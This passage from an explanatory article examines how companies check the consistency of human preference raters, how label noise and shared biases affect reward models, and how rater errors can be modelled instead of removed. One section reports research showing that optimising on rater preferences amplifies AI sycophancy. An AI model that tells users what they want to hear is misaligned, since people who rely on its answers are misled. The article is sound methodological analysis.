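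They then rewrote replies to add one feature at a time and compared the reward models' choices with new majority votes from people. The models disagreed with people on more than half the jargon pairs but only about 15% of the structure pairs. So people do seem to like lists, while raters may have chosen replies with jargon in the training data because those replies also had something else they liked. A consistency check can't distinguish these cases because both produce stable labels.

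Asking raters to justify their choices may not help much either. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI replies and then explained some of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of these 200 cases, and many praised the rejected reply.

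The page showed one reply without its letter or the other reply, which made the swap hard to spot, and some participants who noticed may have kept quiet. The result shows that a sensible written reason isn't strong evidence that the recorded label is the intended one. It also suggests that raters may remember too little about their choices to copy many of them when items are repeated. It doesn't show that participants' preferences were unstable, because nobody chose a second time.

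### Raters who hand the work to a language model

Raters who paste each comparison into a chatbot will probably pass consistency checks easily. The AI judge in *JEV versus LLMs* changed its choice on only 1.4% of identical repeats, which would correspond to an error rate of 0.7%.

Some paid raters use AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, September 2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

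The contractors who review other contractors' work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They aren't allowed to use AI detectors, which the documents describe as unreliable, or to tell a rater what made them suspicious. Most of these signs appear in written comments, so when a rater only chooses between two replies, reviewers have little to check except how long the rater took.

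A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Repeated items would catch the random choices but not the deliberately bad ones. Only known-answer items or a comparison with other people's choices would reveal those.

Raters who use AI carefully are also hard to catch by their writing style. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarizes interviews by New Scientist, quotes a rater who says that only the most careless get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another rater used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a job catching others who did. His employer took screenshots at random moments, and some showed a chatbot open in another tab.

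In October, Shvets (2026) proposed in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that AI labeling might be detected by checking whether the labels are too stable. One human reader and three families of language models divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The human reader did this three times per myth, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. Each model did it ten times.

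The human annotator put the boundaries in similar places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but often changed the labels (0.17 to 0.29). The models' labels were much more stable (0.50 to 0.85). Shvets therefore suggests that labeling presented as human work looks machine-made if its labels are as stable as its boundaries.

The human reader was Shvets, who had also designed the labels, so the study can't show what is normal for people. The models repeated the task almost immediately, which accounts for some of the difference in stability. Comparing boundaries with labels avoids this problem, but one model had nearly the same gap as the human on one myth (0.29 against 0.30).

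Preference labels have no boundaries to compare, so a check can only measure how stable a rater's choices are. A company that treated high stability as suspicious would flag its most careful raters, especially on clear-cut items, and would penalize the behavior that other consistency checks reward.

### How label errors affect reward models

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), an early study of label noise, puts the share of noisy labels in common datasets at 20% to 40%. This share measures disagreement with a reference such as an expert, so it isn't an error rate in the sense used here. For crowdworkers, the cited range is 19% to 37%. If the experts shared the crowdworkers' views and made errors equally often, that range would imply error rates of only about 11% to 25%.

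Gao and colleagues generated labels with a large reward model, flipped some of them, and trained small language models on the result. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped at 45% noise. The experiments were done in 2024 on a model with 770 million parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply to current systems.

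The Bradley–Terry model explains why moderate random noise does limited damage. If the better reply would win with probability *p*, flipping labels at rate ε changes this to

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

As long as ε is below 50%, the better reply still wins more often, but the gap in scores shrinks. At an error rate of 15%, a gap of one point becomes 0.7, two points become 1.2 and three become 1.5. No gap can exceed 1.7, even when the choice is obvious. With enough data, the reward model still ranks replies correctly, but it understates how bad the worst ones are.

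Wu's training experiments fit this pattern. He randomly flipped labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, which already contained some noise, and trained two reward models. The average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy was much less sensitive, and flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points. At 30%, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

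A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss this. When a model was trained with half the labels flipped, the reply it scored highest out of 64 was no better than a random one, as measured by a model trained on the original labels. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of replies to choose from grew.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether the type of error matters. Gao and colleagues found that three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate, including one that fell mainly on close pairs. Wu found that flipping the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. The results may differ because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas the better reply remained more likely to win in all of Gao and colleagues' conditions. An undecided rater chooses almost at random on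 close pairs and doesn't reliably pick the worse reply, so Wu's result is better evidence about a shared bias than about ordinary indecision.

A shared bias can also grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how raters' preference for replies that agree with the user enters the reward model and becomes stronger when developers optimise for that model's scores. If raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time when two replies are otherwise equal, a Bradley–Terry model gives agreement a bonus of 0.2 points. A system that always selects the highest-scoring reply will then choose the agreeing one every time between two such replies.

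Some systematic errors are less harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models that learn from the strength of a preference as well as its direction. When the strength ratings were systematically shifted, average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise. Random noise at 25% reduced it to 80.4%. Labelers who all exaggerate the difference between replies may therefore do much less harm than labelers who all prefer the wrong reply.

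Training methods that tolerate random errors may fail on errors that labelers share. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared preference labels flipped at random with labels flipped to favor shorter replies, using methods that train a language model directly on the labels. Once 20% of labels were flipped in favor of shorter replies, a method designed to handle noise did worse than the standard method it was meant to improve on.

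## Removing, paying and retraining raters who fail

Companies usually remove raters who keep giving conflicting answers. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) says that people who commission labeling use entry requirements and trial tasks to choose raters and verify their work. It criticizes them because they tend to mention raters only to blame them for bad data. To remove raters for low self-agreement, a company needs to set a pass mark, decide how many repeated items to base the score on, and have a rule for whether to keep the labels a removed rater has already supplied.

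### Setting the pass mark

Suppose a company shows each rater ten repeat items and keeps those who give matching labels on at least eight. Someone who tosses a coin every time passes 5.5% of the time, so the rule seems to work well. But a rater with 74.5% self-agreement, the average that Abercrombie and colleagues measured for hate-speech labels, fails about half the time:

$$P(\text{fail}) = 1 - \sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.745^k\,0.255^{10-k} \approx 0.49$$

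More repeats make this worse if the pass mark stays at 80%, because they measure the rater's self-agreement more precisely and its true value is below 80%. They help only if the company also lowers the mark to between 50% and 74.5%.

| Repeats | Matches needed | Rater with 74.5% self-agreement fails | Coin-tosser passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (80%) | 49% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 16 (80%) | 61% | 0.6% |
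| 50 | 40 (80%) | 76% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 14 (70%) | 23% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 32 (64%) | 3.5% | 3.2% |

A company that shows each rater ten repeats a week can collect 50 by pooling five weeks of results. If it instead applies the 8-in-10 rule every week and removes raters the first time they fail, only 3.5% of these ordinary raters will remain after five weeks. With pooling, though, a rater who answers at random keeps working for a month before anyone notices.

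Even the pooled rule mainly catches raters who guess on every item. A rater who pays attention to half the items and guesses on the rest would have self-agreement of about 62% and pass 46% of the time.

The number of raters who are guessing also matters. If 50 of 1,000 raters guess at random and the other 950 are ordinary, the 8-in-10 rule removes 47 guessers and 465 ordinary raters, while the pooled rule removes 48 guessers and 33 ordinary raters.

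Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, making up 5% to 8% of each rater's items. Judging by the table, 20 repeats seem too few for an automatic decision about one rater. For rating scales, they also suggest using clear-cut items to set the threshold, at 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average change between an attentive rater's two scores. That threshold would be too strict for a batch of close calls, because even attentive people change their answers more often on those, as the kidney-allocation study found.

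### What to do with past labels

When a rater fails, the company can discard all of their labels, discard only those made since the last check they passed, or keep the old labels and stop sending new work. Ghafouri and colleagues call discarding everything the simplest option but warn that it may lose good labels. They recommend that someone review a flagged rater's work before excluding it.

Discarding every label from raters who fail loses a lot of data if the rule mostly removes ordinary raters. With three ordinary raters per comparison and the 8-in-10 rule, only 13% of comparisons would keep all three labels, and 12% would have none left.

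Removing raters may bring little benefit when few of them are guessing. If 5% of raters toss coins and the rest have an error rate of 15%, removing every coin-tosser lowers the average error rate from 16.75% to 15%. If 40% toss coins, removing them all lowers it from 29% to 15%, and even the 8-in-10 rule would lower it to about 17%. A strict rule therefore makes more sense for an anonymous crowd than for a team the company has already screened.

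### What filtering did to PluriHarms

Removing raters can also change the majority verdict. In the PluriHarms harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Raters below the median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than those above it, and a rater's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so their errors don't cancel out.

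The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the group, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. Removing the lower-scoring half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% may also overstate the effect. A simulation in an appendix repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the dataset has about that many prompts and the researchers added the two counts, filtering out the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. The researchers also don't report how many verdicts would change if they dropped half the raters at random.

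The measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated items. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores}}.$$

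A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts, and a low value means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

Someone who rates everything near 100 would look consistent on raw variance, but dividing by the rater's own overall variance largely corrects for this. A rater whose scores all fall between 95 and 100, with no pattern by theme, would get a value near 1.

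The top of the scale can still distort the measure if most themes are harmful. In the following example, the strict rater adds 40 points to each of the lenient rater's scores but can't go above 100:

| | Scores in each of three harmful themes | Scores in one mild theme | Average inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50 | 0.65 |
| Strict rater | 90, 100, 100 | 50, 70, 90 | 0.53 |

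The strict rater looks more consistent only because their ratings reached the end of the scale. With one harmful and one mild theme, the difference reverses slightly (0.50 for the lenient rater and 0.56 for the strict one), so this effect depends on the mix of prompts. It could explain part of the correlation, but probably not all.

I think the larger problem is that prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who notices that one question about self-harm comes from a person trying to stay safe will give it a low score and give a more dangerous question a high one. That rater will look more permissive and less consistent than one who gives everything about self-harm a 90. Filtering on this measure might remove the raters who read the prompts most carefully.

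Ghafouri and colleagues modelled 2,216 inconsistency values from 97 raters and found that demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between raters for about 11%. The raters' averages formed a continuous spread without a separate cluster of bad raters, so there was no natural place to put a threshold. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by this measure would improve a reward model.

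### Removing raters or removing items

Filtering can also make little difference. In the hate-speech retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, removing the six of 28 raters who failed attention checks discarded 21% of the labels and barely changed agreement. Raters failed if they missed any of the eight checks, and someone who slips on only 3% of easy items has a 22% chance of missing at least one. If all 28 raters had that error rate, about six would be expected to fail, so those removed may have been as careful as the rest.

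*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* filtered mainly by item. The researchers first dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. They then kept only the "much better" preferences, which were 291 of the remaining 821.

This approach doesn't exclude anyone for being undecided about a close comparison. But it gives more influence to raters who say "much better" more readily than others. It also makes the reward model's accuracy hard to generalize, since the test left out the comparisons that people found closest.

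### Judging consistency without repeats

A company with an existing dataset may have no repeat items to check. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, propose testing whether a language model can predict a rater's labels from a few examples. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, ten comments that a rater had labeled as offensive or not, and asked it to predict that rater's other labels. If its F1 score was below 0.45, they removed the rater. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses offensive labels or predicts too many of them.)

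The method compares each rater's labels with one another, so someone with an unusual but predictable view can stay. It flagged one rater who had labeled a comment against government control of abortion as offensive and another with the same message as inoffensive. However, the two comments weren't equivalent, because the first also complained about rioting and the second insulted religious conservatives.

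Dutta and colleagues tried this on two collections of online comments. At the 0.45 threshold, they kept about 70% of raters in one and 55% in the other, and more than 80% of the comments in both. They then combined the remaining labels separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and tested how well Mistral could predict each group's verdicts. In almost every case, Mistral predicted them better than when all the raters were kept.

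They also compared the method with CrowdTruth, which scores raters largely by their agreement with others. In the first collection, where both methods kept about 70% of raters, F1 was 0.67 to 0.70 after filtering with ARTICLE and 0.64 to 0.67 with CrowdTruth. In the second, F1 was 0.56 to 0.62 with ARTICLE and 0.44 to 0.45 with CrowdTruth.

Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the study used the same model to choose which raters to remove and to run the test, so the remaining labels were the ones that fit it better. No rater labeled the same comment twice, so the study can't show whether unpredictable raters contradict themselves. A rater can also be perfectly predictable and still label badly, for example by calling every comment offensive.

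The scores can also be very noisy. In the first collection, the researchers sampled comments in sets of 20, with the same five people labeling every comment in a set. This leaves about ten labels to test a rater who judged one set. F1 commonly covers only the offensive label. If it does here, a rater who called one of those ten comments offensive would score 0 whenever the model missed that comment, even if the model predicted the other nine labels correctly.

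The two filters would remove mostly different raters. In the second collection, with thresholds that each flagged about half of the 726 raters, ARTICLE flagged 362 people and CrowdTruth 341, but only 104 were on both lists. Two unrelated lists would share about 170. The raters ARTICLE found hard to predict therefore tended to agree with others more than average, which would be surprising if they were careless. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ARTICLE can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from inconsistency.

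### When deletion is defensible

Health economists have had a similar argument about choice experiments, in which people choose between options such as two treatments with different costs and benefits. Some researchers deleted answers that failed a rationality test, for example when someone chose an option that was worse in one respect and no better in any other. Others deleted all the answers from people who always decided by a single feature.

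Lancsar and Louviere (2006) caution in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* that deletion may remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power. They add that models with a random component may be able to account for the odd answers without deleting them. A patient who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical treatments may assume that it is better made. Similarly, a rater who always chooses the more accurate reply, however badly written, has a clear preference that a company might well want to know about.

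A rule can introduce bias even when it ignores raters' opinions. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short replies and repeat their choices 70% of the time, while 40% prefer long replies and repeat theirs 85% of the time. After the 8-in-10 rule is applied, 59% of the remaining raters prefer long replies, because that group held its view more firmly.

The case for deletion is stronger in machine translation. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) compared two ways of checking raters that don't depend on agreement with experts. *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* develops the idea. Raters work out their own way of scoring and count as reliable if they are consistent with their own earlier work, so a strict rater and a lenient one can both pass.

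Deletion is defensible here because the check uses deliberately damaged translations. Almost nobody prefers a sentence with words missing, so a rater who doesn't mark it down has probably made a mistake. A company could do the same with chatbot replies by changing a correct date to a wrong one. This would identify raters who miss errors without penalizing anyone for struggling to choose between two good replies.

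Even so, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators* that the translation filter was too strict, which made evaluations slower and more expensive. They proposed keeping every rater and giving reliable ones more weight. One likely reason the filter is too strict is that it relies on a significance test for each rater, so a careful rater who has judged few damaged translations can fail for lack of evidence.

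### Paying for agreement

A company can also use self-agreement to set pay. Liu and colleagues compare an all-or-nothing bonus, which a rater earns by matching on at least a set number of repeats, with pay that rises in proportion to the share of matches. They measure each scheme by how far the company falls short of the ideal result, in which it could observe attention directly. With *n* repeats, the shortfall shrinks at these rates:

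$$\text{bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{proportional pay: } \frac{1}{n}$$

Increasing the number of repeats from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall by about 56% with a bonus and 75% with proportional pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no other payment scheme can improve on the 1/*n* rate, although another scheme could still have a smaller shortfall at a given *n*.

The bonus does worse because it mainly motivates raters who are near the pass mark. A rater far below the mark has little hope of reaching it, and one far above it gains almost nothing from extra care. Raters will therefore aim a little above the mark, where bad luck can still cost them the whole bonus. If they dislike risk, the company has to pay them more to accept it. Proportional pay rewards each improvement equally, and one unlucky mismatch reduces it only a little.

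These results depend on how raters behave. If raters don't mind risk, proportional pay can achieve the ideal result with any number of repeats. If they choose between a few fixed levels of effort instead of adjusting it gradually, earlier work by Frick and colleagues shows that the bonus scheme's shortfall shrinks exponentially, much faster than either rate above. Liu and colleagues think gradual adjustment is more realistic. That seems right for tiredness and skimming, but deciding whether to paste the task into a chatbot is closer to an either-or choice.

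Both schemes need far more repeats when attentive raters often change their minds. Suppose the company wants raters to label 80% of items attentively. If fully attentive raters would agree with themselves 74.5% of the time instead of 99%, proportional pay needs about nine times as many repeats to reach the same shortfall.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that an inattentive rater chooses at random. A rater who always picks the longer reply does almost no work and earns the maximum under either scheme. Liu and colleagues tested the schemes only in theory and simulations, which didn't include this shortcut. Proportional pay would also give less to a careful rater whose items were close calls than to an equally careful one with easy items, unless the company compared raters on the same items.

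### What raters know about their scores

Raters often don't know how companies judge their work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Only 14% said that the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Almost a third had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid while suspended.

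The survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented. It also covered jobs such as content moderation, and the metrics included speed as well as quality. The interviews still show how removal can go wrong. One worker was suspended from the platform Outlier for three months, received what looked like an automated reply, and returned only because a manager intervened. Another said their work had been rejected without a reason and asked, "How can you improve if you don’t know that?"

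Companies have some reason for secrecy. One worker said her platform withholds details of suspensions to avoid helping scammers, and raters who know which items are repeats can copy their earlier answers. But a company can disclose the pass mark, the number of repeats and the rater's score without identifying the repeated items in advance.

Some poor scores may also be the company's fault. In the survey, 36% said their training was not effective, and many of those with time targets said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One worker said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using guidance that didn't cover the range of AI replies they saw. If many raters contradict themselves on the same items, rewriting the instructions may help more than retraining individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest allowing more time and adding an "unsure" option that raters can use without penalty.

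### Whether retraining works

Retraining is a standard remedy for poor labels, but no controlled study seems to have tested whether it improves self-agreement on preference labels. It is also harder to give feedback on repeat items than on factual questions, because the company can show that a rater's two answers conflict but can't say which is right. A rater told only to be more consistent might adopt a simple rule, such as choosing the longer reply.

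Comparing scores before and after training would be misleading, because raters who fail a short check have often just been unlucky. Among raters with 74.5% self-agreement, those who fail the 8-in-10 rule average 6.3 matches. On the next ten repeats, they will average 7.45, and 51% of them will pass, even if the training did nothing. To measure the training's effect, a company would have to retrain a random half of the raters who failed and give both halves the same new check.

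## Modelling raters' errors instead of removing them

Removing a rater gives their labels a weight of zero, and keeping them usually gives every label the same weight. A company can also choose something in between. Suppose several raters label the same pair of replies, their errors are independent, and either reply is equally likely to be the better one. The most accurate way to combine the labels is a weighted vote, in which a rater with error rate ε gets the weight

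$$w = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Error rate | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |

One rater with a 5% error rate outvotes three with 30% error rates, whose weights add up to 2.54. The decision is close, since the lone rater is right only about 60% of the time when the other three all disagree with them. A fourth rater at 30% would reverse the result. Someone who is wrong 70% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

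Weighting raters doesn't always gain much over removing the weaker ones. If one rater errs on 5% of pairs and four err on 30%, an equal vote is right on 90.3% of pairs. Dropping the four weaker raters raises this to 95.0%, and weighting all five raises it to 95.4%.

The company can estimate a rater's error rate, ε, from repeat items, but small samples can produce extreme weights. A rater with an error rate of 5% has a 14% chance of matching their own earlier answers on all 20 repeats. If that happens, their estimated error rate is zero and their weight is infinite. Adding one imaginary match and one imaginary mismatch to every rater's record brings that weight down to 3.7.

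### Estimating errors from ordinary labels

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates without repeated items or an answer key. An analyst first treats the majority label on each item as correct and counts how often each rater disagrees with it. The analyst then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who disagreed least, and recounts the errors, repeating both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene estimated a separate error rate for each true label, which matters when a rater often misses hate speech but rarely applies that label to other text. In preference labeling, where the names A and B are assigned to responses at random, one rate per rater is usually enough.

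If three raters have error rates of 5%, 30% and 30%, they will disagree with the majority label on 11%, 21% and 21% of items. The first count therefore overestimates the best rater's error rate and underestimates the other two. With enough items, further rounds move the estimates to the true values.

The information comes from how often each pair of raters agrees. If $a_{12}$ is the agreement rate between raters 1 and 2, and so on, then

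$$(1-2\varepsilon_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Here the first rater agrees with each of the others on 68% of items, and the other two agree with each other on 58%. The right-hand side is 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81, so ε₁ is 5%.

The method works only if each item has one right answer and the raters' errors are independent. A rater with a stable minority taste looks like one who makes many mistakes. The method also assumes that a rater errs as often on clear comparisons as on close ones, which is rarely true of preference labels.

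### A Bradley–Terry model with terms for each rater

The Bradley–Terry model already makes close calls less predictable than clear ones. To let raters differ, an analyst can add two terms for each rater *k*:

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\beta_k (r_i - r_j) + b_k s\big)$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of the two replies, and *s* is +1 if the rater sees reply *i* first and −1 otherwise. The sharpness $\beta_k$ sets how strongly the rater's choices follow the scores, and $b_k$ is the rater's position bias. With a $b_k$ of 0.4, a rater chooses the first of two equally good replies 60% of the time. If one reply scores one point higher and $\beta_k$ is 1, the rater chooses it 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. With a three-point difference, the figures are 97% and 93%. Position therefore matters most when the scores are close, as in NVIDIA's earlier collection.

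*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) similarly treats each rater's tendency to favour one position as a fixed effect to detect and remove.

Low sharpness isn't the same as inattention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) sets out both versions: one in which the rater sometimes labels at random, as in the attention model of Liu and colleagues, and one with a sharpness term that runs from 0 for random labels to 1 for the ideal rater. The two can look identical on close calls and very different on easy ones:

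| Gap between the replies | Ideal rater | Guesses on 20% of items | Sharpness of 0.775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 68% | 68% |
| 3 points | 95% | 86% | 91% |
| 6 points | 99.8% | 90% | 99% |

A company therefore needs some clear-cut comparisons to tell which model fits a rater.

Removing a rater is the special case where $\beta_k$ is 0. The scores then drop out of the formula, so the rater's labels can't affect them. A filter in effect allows only two values of β, 0 for the raters it removes and 1 for everyone else.

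How much information that restriction loses depends on how much raters vary. On close calls, the information in a label grows with the square of β, so a rater with a β of 0.5 needs four labels to provide as much information as one label from a rater with a β of 1. If five raters have a β of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 and each gives one label, counting the labels equally provides as much information as 5.0 labels from a rater with a β of 1. Dropping the two raters with the lowest β raises this to 5.9, and weighting everyone by β raises it to 6.6. The best filter therefore gets more than half of the possible gain, but only if the company knows where to set the threshold.

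### What each consistency check adds

*Repeats* show whether a rater with a low β is really answering at random. The shared scores come from everyone's labels, so a rater with firm but unusual tastes may get a β near 0. The formula then predicts 50% self-agreement. If the rater instead matches on 18 of 20 repeats, which would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 attempts, the formula is wrong about that rater, who has stable views (or a fixed habit) that the shared scores don't capture. Ordinary labels can't reveal this if the rater judges each pair only once.

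*Swaps* help to estimate $b_k$. Reversing the order changes the sign of the position term and nothing else, so the bias is half the difference between the log-odds of choosing a reply when it comes first and when it comes second. For a rater who chooses a reply 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second, the bias is about 0.4.

*Triads* test the scores themselves. Leaving position effects aside, the log-odds for A over C must equal the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C. The fitted model also predicts how often cycles should occur. For three outputs spaced one point apart, a rater with a β of 2 should produce cycles in 2.8% of triads. If the rater actually produces them in 12%, either β is too high or the rater's preferences don't fit one set of scores.

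Even with all three checks, an analyst cannot determine the scale of β from the data, because doubling every β and halving every score gives the same predictions. Reversing the sign of every β and every score also leaves the predictions unchanged, as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out in its account of earlier models. Analysts usually set the average β to 1, which assumes that raters are right more often than wrong.

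### Crowd-BT and its successors

The best-known model of this kind is Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen, Paul Bennett and colleagues published in 2013. It assumes that a rater reports their Bradley–Terry choice with probability $\eta_k$ and the opposite choice otherwise:

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_i-r_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_j-r_i)$$

An η of 1 describes an ideal rater, 0.5 someone who labels at random, and 0 someone who reverses every label, perhaps after mixing up the buttons. To keep the estimates stable when comparisons are few, Chen's team added an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by an ideal rater. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes this method, which pulls all the scores closer together.

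Later models change the rater term or use it differently. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) combines Bradley–Terry scores with Dawid and Skene's error rates in a setting where every comparison costs money. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several models that estimate each rater's precision along with the scores.

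Most of these models rank a fixed list of items, each of which appears in many comparisons. In chatbot training, a reply may appear only once, which is too little data to estimate its score separately. The reward model has to predict scores from the text instead, and the rater terms have to be part of its training. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* does this for sequences of actions by replacing the difference between item scores with the difference between learned rewards.

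### Filtering and modelling on the same comparisons

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) offers one of the few direct tests. Its model, BBQ, assumes that a rater makes a Bradley–Terry choice with probability *q* and otherwise tosses a coin. This is the Crowd-BT formula with *q* = 2η − 1, except that *q* can't go below zero, so BBQ can ignore a rater who reverses labels but can't correct the reversed labels. BBQ differs from Crowd-BT mainly in how it fits the data and in its starting assumptions about scores and raters.

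BBQ also judges each label separately. If *p* is the current probability of the choice the rater made, the probability that the rater was paying attention is

$$\gamma = \frac{q\,p}{q\,p + (1-q)/2}.$$

With *q* at 0.8, γ is 88% for a choice that the scores made 95% likely and 29% for one they made 5% likely, so a surprising label counts about a third as much as an expected one. The rater's new *q* is roughly the average of these values, and the two steps alternate as in Dawid and Skene's method.

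Aczel and colleagues collected comparisons of images from 28 compression models. Some raters had passed checks of their eyesight and display, and others had not been screened. The researchers resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method put the official winner first:

| Raters included | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
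| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Everyone | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Filtering raters and then using the plain model (98.9%) worked almost as well as modelling errors without a filter (99.3%), and doing neither was much worse. But modelling needs some good raters to learn from, and even BBQ picked the official winner only 61% of the time from unscreened raters alone. The choice of method hardly affected the ranking as a whole, which had a correlation of about 0.92 with the official ranking for every method, with either the screened raters or everyone.

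The benefit was small on comparisons of AI text. In HUMAINE, a collection of more than 100,000 comparisons, BBQ found the official winner 98.5% of the time and the plain model 97.4%. On MT-Bench, all three methods always picked the same winner. In a dataset from five raters, probably the researchers who built it, the plain model gave a slightly more stable ranking than BBQ.

These results may not generalize far. The filter tested raters' eyesight and screens, not their consistency. The Crowd-BT results come from a simplified version written at Google. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of rater evaluation and paid for the image study. No study seems to have taken one set of chatbot preference labels, removed inconsistent raters in one version and modelled their errors in another, then trained a reward model on each.

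### How video researchers moved away from rejection

People who test video quality have dealt with the same choice for longer. Viewers score clips, usually from 1 to 5, and researchers average the scores. A standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), called BT.500, sets out a rule for rejecting viewers. (The BT has nothing to do with Bradley–Terry.)

For each clip, the rule counts a viewer's score as an outlier if it is at least two standard deviations from the average, or about 4.5 if the scores are far from a normal distribution. It rejects the viewer if at least 5% of their scores are outliers and these are fairly evenly divided between high and low. The second condition protects viewers who are strict or lenient.

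Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, proposed keeping everyone. They treat each score as the sum of the clip's quality, the viewer's bias and random noise. The amount of noise depends on the viewer's inconsistency and on how hard the content is to judge. A later version by Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, drops the content term. If $u_{ij}$ is viewer *i*'s score for clip *j*, $\Delta_i$ the viewer's bias and $v_i$ their inconsistency, the estimated quality is

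$$\psi_j = \frac{\sum_i (u_{ij}-\Delta_i)/v_i^2}{\sum_i 1/v_i^2}.$$

A viewer whose scores scatter by half a point gets four times the weight of one whose scores scatter by a full point.

In one Netflix dataset, a software fault had scrambled four viewers' scores among the clips, which provided a useful test. All four viewers had enough outliers to fail the first condition of the BT.500 rule, but the rule rejected only three, because the fourth's outliers were too lopsided. The model estimated a very high inconsistency for all four, and so gave their scores very little weight.

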